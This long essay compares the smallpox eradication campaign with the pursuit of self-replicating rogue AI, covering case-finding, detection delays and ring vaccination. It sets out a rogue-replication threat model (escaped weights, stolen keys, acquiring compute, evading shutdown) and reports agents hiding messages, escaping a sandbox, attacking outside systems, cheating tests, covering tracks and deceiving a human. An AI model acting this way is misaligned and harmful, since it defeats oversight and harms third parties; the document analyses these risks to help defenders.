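# Smallpox eradication as a model for hunting down rogue AI

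## The smallpox campaign and the rogue AI problem

Smallpox, a contagious disease that afflicted people for at least 3,000 years, is the only human disease ever eradicated. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, led the campaign. Health workers searched for cases, vaccinated the people around each one, and kept searching after the last case until independent experts agreed that none remained.

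In the 2020s, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence began to describe AI systems that might copy themselves onto computers without permission and keep running when people try to switch them off. Someone would then have to hunt down the copies. The smallpox campaign is the obvious precedent, since it pursued a spreading virus until none was left at large. How well the precedent applies depends on how much of the campaign's success came from the searchers' methods and how much from the nature of the virus.

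### The disease and how it spread

The variola virus, which causes smallpox, spread in droplets during close contact with a sick person and sometimes on clothing or bedding, according to WHO's *Smallpox*. The US CDC's *Clinical Signs and Symptoms of Smallpox* puts the incubation period at 10 to 14 days in most cases, with a range of 7 to 19. During this period, an infected person had no symptoms and could not pass the virus on. Then came about four days of high fever, headache, backache and vomiting. As the fever eased, a rash broke out, first in the mouth and throat, then on the face and limbs, then on the trunk. The spots filled with fluid, hardened into deep pustules, crusted over and fell off about two weeks after the rash began.

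Variola major, the common and severe form of smallpox, killed about 30% of unvaccinated patients. A milder strain, variola minor, killed about 1%. Survivors often had pitted scars for life, mostly on the face. They also had long-lasting immunity. The CDC notes that the virus does not persist in the body after recovery, so survivors could no longer infect others.

Accounts differ slightly on when smallpox patients became infectious. WHO dates it from the fever, while *Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), the official history that WHO published, dates it from the rash, a few days later. On either account, patients could not infect anybody until they were ill.

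The smallpox vaccine was the first successful vaccine. Edward Jenner, an English doctor, created it in 1796 after observing that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a related and much milder infection, did not catch smallpox. By the 1960s manufacturers could freeze-dry the vaccine so that it survived tropical heat, and a single dose protected a person for years.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one case produces. Its value with no countermeasures is called R0. If ten people have smallpox and R is 3, they infect 30 others, who infect 90, who infect 270. If vaccination and isolation bring R down to a half, the same ten people infect five, those five infect two or three, and the chain ends after another round or two. Holding R below 1 everywhere for long enough is sufficient to end transmission, even if some people remain unprotected.

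To know how much time there is to act, a health worker needs both R and the generation time, the average interval from one infection to the next that it causes. The official history gives 10 to 14 days for smallpox. The rise from ten cases to 270 in the example above therefore takes about five or six weeks, long enough for a team to hear of an outbreak, drive to it and start work.

### The campaign, 1959 to 1980

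In 1959 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, committed WHO to eradicating smallpox worldwide. The campaign at first relied on vaccinating whole populations and had little success. In 1966 the Assembly renewed the commitment and approved funding for it, and the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme began in 1967.

The smallpox eradication programme planned for national campaigns to vaccinate at least 80% of the people in every area, and for each country to build a system for detecting cases, investigating them and containing outbreaks. Fenner and colleagues admit in *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980* that the 80% target had no epidemiological basis; planners chose it because they thought a well-run programme could achieve it. The programme's handbook made the presence or absence of smallpox the final test, since a country could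 vaccinate almost everyone and still not know whether the disease had gone. Over the following years the emphasis moved towards detection and containment, and towards ring vaccination, which means vaccinating the contacts of each known case.

Smallpox was eliminated region by region. Latin America was free of it within four years of the 1967 launch, and Asia about four years after that. The Horn of Africa was the last region to be cleared. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, who developed the rash in October 1977. One further outbreak, in 1978, came from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. In December 1979 a commission of scientists from 19 countries certified that transmission had stopped, and in May 1980 the World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox.

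The smallpox campaign that would serve as a model for hunting down rogue AI had a modest central operation. WHO never had more than 150 professional staff, including consultants, working on smallpox in any year, and no more than six of them worked at headquarters. They guided programmes in more than 50 countries that at times involved as many as 150,000 workers. WHO's own budget for the work seldom exceeded 2.4 million dollars a year in constant dollars, and large donations took more than seven years to arrive. WHO could not order any country to take part and had to rely on what Fenner and colleagues call "moral suasion". Several states, including the People's Republic of China, were not yet members when the programme began, and WHO did not have adequate communications with every country until 1979. Civil wars in Ethiopia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda disrupted the work. Fenner and colleagues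 reject the later recollection, held by people inside and outside WHO, that the campaign was generously financed and run on military lines.

A small staff with little money and no power of command eradicated smallpox. Their method may have been very good, or the target may have been unusually easy, and the official history gives a good deal of support to the second explanation. It calls smallpox control, in principle, "one of the simplest and most straightforward of disease control activities". One vaccination gave lasting protection, and villagers could recognise the rash as readily as programme staff. Only patients with the rash passed on the virus, and then only to close contacts, and cases followed one another slowly enough for epidemics to be noticed. Nearly all of the reasons it gives are facts about the virus or the vaccine, and none concerns the searchers' skill.

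### What a rogue AI population would be

A trained AI model is a large file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. A running model becomes an agent when it is given tools, such as a web browser and a command line, and acts in a loop, planning a step, taking it and using the result to plan the next. A rogue AI population is a set of running agents that no one has authorised or controls and that can add more agents to the set. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, uses the term "rogue replication" for much the same thing and stresses that the population sustains itself.

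The smallpox campaign counted sick people, but it is harder to define a member of a rogue AI population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, give the most careful definition so far. They count active systems, meaning systems that are running and can help to add others. Copying the weights to a new disk, renting a server or restarting a process adds to the population only if it results in an additional working member. A controlling agent and the sub-agents it directs count as one member if they act as one system. New members need not be exact copies, since a population can also grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running. Under this definition, a stored file is a dormant copy, which is not a case but which someone or something could turn into one.

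The same two authors treat growth as a balance of additions and losses. In their simplest version, each member of the population makes one attempt to add new members during a fixed interval. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a successful attempt adds κ members on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ of its members to detection, shutdown or exhausted budgets. The population grows when κ*q* is greater than μ and shrinks when it is less.

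A member that faces a loss rate of μ lasts 1/μ intervals on average, so over its life it adds κ*q*/μ others. That ratio is the software counterpart of the reproduction number, R. For example, with invented numbers, if each copy adds 0.3 copies a week and a fifth of all copies disappear each week, the average copy lasts five weeks and R is 1.5. If the pursuers double the rate of removal, R falls to 0.75 and the population shrinks. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and offer it as a framework for discussion rather than a forecast. They also extend it to populations whose members cooperate, where the results differ.

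### How one could arise

In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a rogue replication threat model, a step-by-step account of how that harm could come about. It has shaped much of the later discussion, and other researchers have added detail to its steps or changed them.

A rogue AI population could form after a model's weights get out, whether a developer publishes them, someone steals them, or the system copies them out itself. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, authorities might still stop the file from spreading if only a few people received it, but they would find it extremely hard to verify that no one had made another copy. Crawley and Tanaka point out that a population could also form without an escape. Agents could run extra agents on stolen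 API keys (the credentials that let a program use a model on its provider's servers), or break into other people's computers and install models whose weights are already public. Stolen keys would be easier to deal with, because a provider that notices them can cancel them, whereas nobody can recall a published file.

Next the system needs money, or a way of doing without it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the example of North Korea, which has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. Crime may not be necessary. One participant in a forum discussion, *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, suggests that a rogue system could do freelance work or run a software business, and expects this income to be much harder to spot than theft.

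A rogue AI with money could buy computing power, and earlier AI systems already had some of the skills to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that by 2023, METR's evaluations had found that systems built on GPT-4 and Claude could navigate websites to obtain computing resources and set up basic servers to run a model. One system persuaded a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, by claiming to have poor eyesight. A rogue AI could also steal computing power. Criminals already break into other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka see this as a precedent for AI agents acquiring hardware.

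The system then installs its weights and software on the new machine and starts them. If the new copy can do everything the first one did, the cycle repeats.

The last step is to survive the response. How hard that would be depends partly on hardware, and the sources differ on how much of an obstacle it is. *The Closing Window* rates it very likely that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, because frontier models are relatively small. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) counts hardware as an obstacle, since the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more of it. Both can be right, because a cluster may be far more powerful than a hijacked office computer and still be small enough to escape notice among the world's data centres. If so, weaker rogue systems could run in many more places than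 the strongest ones.

*The Closing Window* says that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult, and cites a RAND study of last resorts that include high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to switch off the global internet. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further and says that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once replication is reliable. That seems too strong, because seizing a server removes any copies running on it, and whether R is above 1 depends on how fast copies are removed as well as how fast they replicate. It is still unclear whether people can remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves, and how much this would disrupt everyone else who uses the same networks.

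### Where matters stand in October 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 30 countries back, concluded in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to escape human control, but not enough to do so. Long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Researchers had seen persistence, a system's ability to keep running when people try to stop it, only in certain laboratory settings. In one study a model copied to new servers what the experimenters had told it were its own code and weights. Outside such settings, models could not reliably get past steps such as cloud computing companies' identity checks.

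Some of the evidence for that judgement is old for this field. The review's replication tests come from the UK AI Security Institute and cover Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. Even those two did well at obtaining computing power, though their results on the other tests were uneven. The review also reported that the length of tasks that agents could handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

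Later evidence points to greater ability. In May the Palisade paper reported that language models, under test conditions, could break into computers and copy themselves from one machine to the next. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing set up a message board inside the company's infrastructure, shared what they had learned about vulnerabilities and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Crawley and Tanaka treat this as a case of agents recruiting agents that were already running. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were an imminent concern. Reliability has lagged behind ability. Reid and colleagues still find that agents lose track of a task over long stretches, which matters for a system that would have to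 pay its bills and avoid detection for months.

None of this amounts to a rogue population in the sense defined above. The July agents worked together on a large scale, but they ran on machines that their developer controlled. No public report up to early October 2026 describes a self-sustaining population at large, and Crawley and Tanaka, writing this month, discuss one as a future risk. The absence of reports is weaker evidence than it would be for smallpox, because a population that hid well would go unreported.

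### The comparison

Which features of smallpox, and of the campaign against it, made eradication possible, and which would be missing if the target were an intelligent adversary that copies itself? Parts of an answer exist in separate literatures. Computer scientists have long modelled malware as an epidemic with a reproduction number, as *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) notes in passing. Crawley and Tanaka take their mathematics from ecology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses vaccines, masks and hand-washing to illustrate the value of layered defences. But no published work appears to compare the smallpox campaign with the pursuit of rogue AI at length.

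We know what happened to smallpox from the historical record, but predictions about a rogue AI population rely on models, laboratory tests and one or two alarming incidents. Any comparison between the virus and the software that is not attributed to a named source is an inference, like the step from Crawley and Tanaka's equation to R, and nobody has had the chance to test it.

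## Finding every case

Smallpox programme staff had to know where an outbreak was before they could isolate patients or vaccinate around it. For its first six years, the programme relied heavily on routine reports from health workers. By September 1973, those reports, mass vaccination and a simple form of surveillance and containment (searching for cases, then isolating patients and vaccinating around each outbreak) had stopped transmission everywhere except Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

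Smallpox persisted in India despite high levels of immunity from vaccination. Fenner and colleagues attributed this partly to crowding and partly to health staff, who frequently suppressed reports of cases. When investigators began to trace outbreaks more carefully in 1974, they found that importation was another cause. Of the 6,227 Indian outbreaks whose source they identified over two years, 18% had come from outside the state, compared with 2% from outside the province in Ethiopia. Smallpox could therefore return to an Indian state that had cleared its own cases if a neighbouring state had missed or hidden some.

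### How the searches worked

In the summer of 1973 WHO and Indian staff planned to visit every inhabited place in the search area and either find cases there or confirm that there were none. They borrowed health workers from other programmes. Each worker visited one to three villages a day, on foot or by bicycle, and each supervisor oversaw five to ten workers. At that rate the searchers could cover a state in seven to ten days. A national search in India took more than 120,000 people. Ethiopia and Somalia had few health staff, so the programme hired temporary workers there. Local people who knew the terrain, even those who could not read, searched better than educated people from the cities.

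The searcher's main tool was a recognition card, a picture of a smallpox patient on heavy paper in a plastic case. He introduced himself, explained the visit, held up the card and asked about suspected cases. He then told people about the reward for reporting a case and where to report one. This required no laboratory and very little training, because the villagers did most of the diagnosing.

At first, searchers questioned the village head, the postman and the watchman, then people at schools, tea-shops, markets, temples and bus stations. Schoolchildren often knew of possible cases 10 kilometres or more away. In Ethiopia, search workers took loud hailers to weekly markets. Diligent workers did all of this, but many others made only a token effort and missed cases. By the autumn of 1974, outbreaks were few enough for the programme to switch to visiting every house.

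Searchers came back every four to eight weeks in endemic areas and every two to three months elsewhere, with extra searches where the risk was high or the previous work had been poor. They had to repeat the search because someone who had caught smallpox the week before would have looked well. A newly infected person took about two weeks or slightly longer to develop the rash and infect others, so an outbreak that began just after a search could pass through two to four generations of infection before the next one. Cases therefore also had to be reported in other ways between searches.

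The most effective method was to pay people to report cases. Indonesia offered the first reward in 1972, and most Indian states sanctioned one of 50 rupees at the start of 1974, when some labourers earned 10 rupees a day or less. Many officials had resisted, fearing that people would then expect money for reporting any illness, but this did not happen. Health workers kept quiet about the reward, hoping to collect it themselves, until the programme offered separate rewards to the person who reported a case and the worker who investigated it. Bangladesh paid out about 27,000 US dollars in rewards in all.

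The share of outbreaks reported by the public varied by country. In India, house-to-house searches found 62% of the 3,161 outbreaks recorded in 1974 and 1975, and the public reported only 8%. In Somalia in 1977, house searches found 37% of 141 outbreaks and the public reported 48%. The Somali programme had advertised its reward before it organised house searches, and young nomads found they could earn money by looking for cases.

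The programme also measured how quickly it found outbreaks. Its managers believed they should detect at least 75% within 14 days of the first patient falling ill, roughly one generation of the disease. India reached 57%, Somalia 60% and Bangladesh just over 70%, yet all three eradicated smallpox. Late detection made an outbreak bigger, but the teams could still contain it, and the programme used each late discovery to find out what had gone wrong.

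### Checking the searchers

India's first national search, in 1973, found more than 10,000 cases, far more than anyone had expected. Supervisors reported that their workers had searched 90% of villages, but when surveillance teams checked separately, they found that the workers had covered less than half.

From then on, higher-level officials and special teams independently checked 5 to 20% of localities after each search. If they found that workers had reached less than 85% of the villages or urban sectors in an area, the whole area had to be searched again. The programme later raised the minimum to 90%. The assessors deliberately went to the places that workers were most likely to skip, such as the villages furthest from a health unit and those with many migrants or very poor people. In India they visited 3 million households in 107,000 villages after each search.

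Checking methods improved too. Early assessors asked the village leader whether a searcher had come and looked for a poster or a mark on a wall. Later ones asked individual households how large the reward was and where to report a case. Those answers were harder to fake than a supervisor's figure for villages covered, because thousands of villagers would have to know the size of the reward.

Workers also had to report chickenpox, measles and other illnesses with a rash. Assessors compared the numbers between areas, and special teams searched again wherever few such cases had turned up. An idle searcher would report no smallpox, just as a good searcher would in a district without the disease, but the idle one would probably report no chickenpox either.

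The programme also separated the job of finding cases from the job of containing them. In heavily infected areas, health workers who found cases had been given the extra work of containing them, which gave them a reason not to look very hard.

### Cases that people hid or missed

Some health staff suppressed reports, which was a different problem from staff skipping villages. An outbreak in a district with good vaccination figures reflected badly on the people who had supplied them, which presumably explains some of the suppression. House-to-house searches by outsiders and a reward notice on every tenth house let villagers report cases to the programme without relying on the local official.

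Missed cases were common even where nobody had a motive to hide them. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War. Most began when someone brought the disease home from abroad, and half involved four cases or fewer. Among the 30 outbreaks with detailed enough records, the median outbreak had 3 cases and lasted one generation of transmission when doctors recognised the first case, compared with 27.5 cases and three generations when they did not.

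Recognition depended largely on how the first patient looked. Doctors identified the first case in all 9 outbreaks where the illness was typical, but in only 3 of the 13 where it was atypical, meaning milder than usual or with an uncharacteristic rash, and in 2 of the 6 where it was haemorrhagic, a rare and usually fatal form with internal bleeding. Vaccination could cause atypical illness, and most countries required travellers to carry a vaccination certificate. So the travellers most likely to bring smallpox home were also more likely to have a form that doctors would miss. The numbers are small, and these 30 outbreaks tended to be larger than those with sparser records, but the gap between 3 cases and 27.5 is wide.

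In 1966 variola minor, the mild strain of smallpox, escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, and health authorities did not recognise the outbreak until around the 45th case. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* puts the threshold for that outbreak at about nine infections, beyond which the chance of an outbreak dying out by itself is less than one in a thousand. When smallpox escaped from a laboratory in the city again in 1978, doctors quickly isolated the first patient and the one person she had infected, and the outbreak went no further.

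Variola minor gave the programme similar trouble in remote parts of Ethiopia and Somalia. Patients felt well enough to work and travel, their neighbours usually did not isolate them, and the disease persisted for long periods. It rarely left the lasting facial scars that had shown investigators in Asia where smallpox had been, so searchers had to return repeatedly to confirm it was gone. The programme used the same vaccine but did less well against this strain, which was easier to overlook.

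### Why visibility decides whether control works

In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) asked when health authorities can stop an outbreak by isolating people who show symptoms. Their answer uses R0 and θ (theta), the share of infections that people pass on before they develop symptoms or without ever developing them.

Suppose that isolation takes effect at the first symptom and succeeds in a fraction ε of cases. The reproduction number falls to

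R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

The term 1 − ε covers the patients whom isolation fails to stop, and εθ covers the infections that the others cause before anyone can tell they are ill. If isolation is perfect, ε is 1 and the formula becomes R = R0 × θ. The outbreak then dies out when R is below 1, which means θ must be less than 1/R0. Isolation can therefore succeed only if the average patient infects fewer than one person before falling ill.

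Smallpox patients infected almost no one before the rash appeared, so θ is near zero. With an R0 of 5, perfect isolation would bring R close to zero. If isolation works in 90% of cases, R is 0.5 and the outbreak still dies out. At 75%, R is 1.25 and the outbreak grows, even though every case is visible. Fraser and his co-authors concluded that 90% effective isolation could not guarantee control of smallpox across the whole plausible range of R0, and that health workers would also need to trace contacts.

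The table gives the ranges that Fraser and colleagues estimated for four diseases, and the product of the two quantities calculated from those ranges. For COVID-19, it uses R0 values of 2 and 3, which are examples from *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski, 2020). It also uses an estimate cited in that paper that a third to a half of transmission came from people who had not yet developed symptoms.

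| Disease | R0 | Share of transmission without symptoms (θ) | R under perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 20% | 0 to 2 |
| SARS (2003) | 2 to 4 | under 11% | under 0.5 |
| COVID-19 (2020) | 2 to 3 | 33 to 50% | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30 to 50% | up to about 10 |
| HIV | 1 to 5 | over 80% | 0.8 to 5 |

SARS and COVID-19 are caused by closely related viruses with overlapping R0 values. Health authorities contained SARS after about 800 deaths, but COVID-19 killed millions and still circulates. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, name transmission from people without symptoms as a key reason for the difference. The amount of virus in SARS patients peaked 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, which left several days to isolate them before they were most infectious. People with COVID-19 had often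 infected others by the time they felt unwell. Even perfect isolation would have been marginal against COVID-19, and isolation in January 2020 was far from perfect. In the data that Thompson, Lovell-Read and Obolski studied, the average time from first symptoms to hospital fell from about 6.5 days to 2 that month. With an R0 of 3, an improvement of that size would have brought R below 1 only if less than 3% of transmission had come from people with few symptoms.

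HIV does not spread very easily, but "Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable" (2004) concluded that isolation and contact tracing would have done little to control the early epidemic, since most transmission happens during the years when carriers look and feel healthy. A low R0 and slow growth therefore do not help much if nobody can detect the cases.

In this framework, if patients have symptoms for a week before anyone isolates them, the infections from that week also count towards θ. The near-zero θ for smallpox is therefore a best case that assumes somebody acts on the rash as soon as it appears. In India, where 43% of outbreaks went undetected for more than 14 days, θ was much higher in practice. The recognition cards, rewards and repeat searches brought it back down towards the best case.

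### What the rash of a rogue AI would be

Finding every rogue AI would require some equivalent of a symptom, a sign that outsiders can observe and distinguish from ordinary computing. Smallpox set a high standard because its rash was hard to miss and patients could not choose whether to develop it.

Network traffic might reveal some cases. A system that copies itself to a new machine has to move its weights, and the network's operator can see a large transfer. But businesses move large files all the time, and encryption hides their contents. An agent that recruits systems already running elsewhere may not need to move weights.

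Payments leave better records. A system that rents servers needs an account, a means of payment and a way past the provider's identity checks. If it pays with a stolen card, the card's owner will eventually complain, but perhaps not for weeks. If it pays with money from freelance work, it looks like any other small customer who pays on time.

Heavy use of computing power would also be a clue. The owner of a hijacked machine may notice that it has become slow or expensive to run, but a busy rented server would not look unusual. The most capable models should be easier to detect this way, if they do need specialised hardware.

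Harm to victims is the sign most like the smallpox rash, because it gives someone a reason to report it. A person whose files have been stolen will look for an explanation. But a system that supported itself through legitimate earnings would have no victims to report it.

Unlike the rash, all four signs are partly under the system's control. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, and that some of these agents had tried to cover their tracks. Smallpox investigators also met concealment and found it especially hard to trace infections among smugglers and others engaged in illicit activities, but an infected smuggler who lied about where he had been still had the rash.

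In Fraser's model, θ is the share of copying that happens unseen. If no copy ever shows a sign, θ is 1, and pursuers who instantly disable every copy that reveals itself will not reduce R at all. Their chances are better if concealment is partial and copying is slow. If R0 is 1.5, the threshold 1/R0 is two-thirds, so pursuers with a perfect response could still win as long as less than two-thirds of copying is unseen.

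A system that hides by avoiding large transfers, stolen machines and conspicuous spending will copy itself more slowly, but hiding still raises R whenever it cuts removals by a larger proportion than it cuts copying. To illustrate with invented numbers, take again a population in which each copy adds 0.3 copies a week and pursuers remove a fifth of the copies each week, so that R is 1.5. If the copies operate quietly, each might add only 0.1 copies a week, while pursuers find only one in twenty. R is then 0.1 divided by 0.05, which is 2. The quiet population grows at 5% a week instead of 10%, but it is harder to get rid of. If the pursuers double their rate of removal, the noisy population shrinks, while the quiet one stays the same size.

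Searchers who cannot rely on symptoms can test people who seem healthy. Mass testing did this for COVID-19, and the polio campaign has had to look for the virus itself because most polio infections cause no symptoms. The counterpart for AI would be inspecting data centres and cloud accounts that have given no cause for suspicion. A target that hides better may not call for putting more effort into such inspections. Demers, Fagan and colleagues (2023), in *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*, modelled how to divide scarce tests between people with and without symptoms. More transmission before symptoms made a disease harder to control, but it sometimes reduced the share of tests that should go to people without symptoms, depending on how fast the disease spread and how long infected people took to become infectious.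 With few inspectors, following up alarms may find more rogue copies than random checks would, even though the alarms miss many.

### Two detection delays in 2026

The best evidence on how quickly people notice misbehaving AI agents comes from two incidents at OpenAI. Neither involved a self-sustaining population of agents, and in the larger one, in July, the agents ran on their developer's own systems.

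The July incident began with tests of cybersecurity skill. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, and that it had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do. The agents were meant to work separately, but they communicated through Artifactory, a service OpenAI provided for installing software. They then broke out of the sandbox through a flaw in Artifactory and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the tests.

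*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events behind the attack from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task found it could write files to Artifactory. A few days later, another agent left a note there asking for help, and others began to read the notes and reply. On 26 May, agents gained indirect access to the internet. On 4 July, 57 days after the first file, their activity overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI cancelled the compromised credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the flaw.

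This did not end the problem. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that agents began hiding messages in directory names on 8 July. More than 50 agents found the new message board within hours. Over the next several days, about 1,200 used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face, which ran from 11 to 13 July.

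Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and issued an alert. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026) describes days of speculation about an "external AI agent" before OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own. OpenAI had made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and partly by luck. According to Willison, after its own investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

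In the other incident, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, one to three months later. One agent opening files it should not have is a much smaller matter than the July attack, and the longer delay fits the idea that incidents that cause little disturbance take longer to find.

Nine days would have been a good result for smallpox, where the target was 14. That target made sense because 14 days was about one generation of the disease, but the July agents spread much faster. If joining the message board counts as recruitment, the group grew from one agent to more than 50 in hours, so nine days would span many generations. The board could recruit only agents that OpenAI had already started, which limited the group's growth, and a population that had to find its own hardware would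 probably spread more slowly. Still, a detection standard for rogue AI would have to be based on the speed of copying, and could turn out to be hours.

These delays could be longer or shorter than those in a real hunt. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off, and it says in its report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which suggests a prepared developer could do better. But OpenAI owned the machines, whereas people hunting a rogue population would be searching computers that belonged to others, many of whom would not know anything was wrong.

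The July agents were also not very good at hiding. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026) reports that they tried to keep their plans secret, yet they crashed a service that other systems depended on and broke into a company that was bound to investigate. The 4 July outage was a symptom. OpenAI acted on it but treated the outbreak as contained four days before the messages resumed.

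Nobody checked the search for other incidents the way assessors in India checked the search for smallpox cases. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one working under contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the inquiry to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. In India the assessors chose where to look, and they picked the places that searchers were most likely to have neglected. An equivalent check would have let METR choose the weeks, including some in which OpenAI believed nothing had happened.

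The investigators had trouble even with that one week. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They saw no instance of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed it.

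Reporting is voluntary too. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed smaller incidents with rogue agents, but Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress, has called for mandatory reporting because he says he cannot otherwise know whether the July attack was unprecedented. A company that admits to an incident invites regulatory scrutiny and bad publicity, so it has much the same reason to keep quiet as an Indian health officer with an outbreak in his district. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones.

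Logs would help, but they contain only what somebody noticed. The Indian programme changed because of a figure for the share of villages that searchers had missed. Outside assessors could get a similar figure for AI by planting harmless test agents on a company's systems, without telling the monitoring staff, and measuring how many the staff find and how quickly. The assessors could also borrow the chickenpox check, because agents that cheat on tests or exceed their permissions are common enough that a developer who never reports any is probably not looking for them.

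## How ring vaccination stops an outbreak

After a searcher reported a smallpox case, a team had to reach the village and stop the virus from spreading to anyone new. The eradication programme took about eight years to learn how to do this well, mostly from its own failures.

### The procedure

A team member first confirmed that the illness was smallpox, which the rash usually distinguished from chickenpox and measles. The team then isolated the patient, preferably at home. Lane (2006) explains in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox* that many West African communities hid patients because they saw a smallpox hospital as a death sentence. No treatment existed, and relatives fed patients better than hospitals did. Hospitals also spread the disease. Fenner and colleagues knew of only one hospital in any endemic country, in Madras, that isolated smallpox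 patients properly before programme staff introduced the practice. Staff often called the others "smallpox transmission hospitals".

Next, the team listed the patient's contacts and vaccinated them. Smallpox passed mainly between close contacts, so patients could usually name the people at risk. Those people cooperated once they learned that the vaccine might still save them. Many of the CDC's field officers had previously traced contacts of people with sexually transmitted infections in the United States. To vaccinate every contact, teams often returned to a village several times or stayed overnight to reach people who had been at market or in distant fields.

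The team monitored the vaccinated contacts so that it could isolate anyone with a fever before the rash appeared. It also vaccinated a second ring, the contacts of the contacts, in case a vaccination failed or nobody had named a contact. This second ring often included the entire village.

The team also tried to trace the infection back to its source, since whoever had infected the first patient might have infected others elsewhere. A few investigators prided themselves on finding the source of every outbreak, while some otherwise competent epidemiologists consistently failed to find it. Passing the information to other teams was also hard. Most informants could not read or write, so officials spelled the names of people and villages by ear, and the receiving team often had trouble finding the person or even the village.

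### How the method began in Nigeria

Ring vaccination is older than the eradication campaign. Shortly after the Second World War, C. W. Dixon faced an outbreak in Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, with very little vaccine. He vaccinated people living in tents with cases, and those in the surrounding tents only if there was vaccine left. He called this "ring vaccination". In 1964, a WHO expert committee still called for vaccinating 100% of the population, because it assumed smallpox was contagious enough to reach every isolated pocket of unprotected people.

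In November 1966 William Foege, an epidemiologist working with the CDC, was training staff in Nigeria's Eastern Region while he waited for vehicles and supplies. According to *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of WHO's official history, a missionary told his team in early December about smallpox in a small village. They borrowed transport and, as a training exercise, vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads. The outbreak ended in four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with their own radio network helped find two more outbreaks, of 14 and 5 cases, and both ended within three weeks. Lane dates these events to early 1967, but *Smallpox eradication in west and central Africa revisited* (Foege, 1998) dates them to 1966.

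Foege's team had expected many more outbreaks but found no others in the area. The last recorded epidemic there had been in 1950, even though few people away from the roads had been vaccinated since. In the five months since the first patient arrived from the north, the disease had moved slowly south, sometimes passing through four generations of cases within one family compound.

The team concentrated on places where it knew smallpox was present. Officers in each province collected weekly reports and sent them by radio to the regional capital, Enugu. Most cases were along the northern border, so the team vaccinated 46,500 people there within a week and then moved into neighbouring areas. On 30 May 1967 the region seceded from Nigeria as Biafra, and petrol became scarce. The team still ran a mass vaccination campaign in June around Enugu, the last infected area. Transmission appeared to have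 stopped by the end of that month, after the team had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people.

Lane credits this result to a switch from mass vaccination to containment. The official history records that the team did both, vaccinating whole towns as well as the contacts of patients. The new part was sending the vaccine to wherever the cases were.

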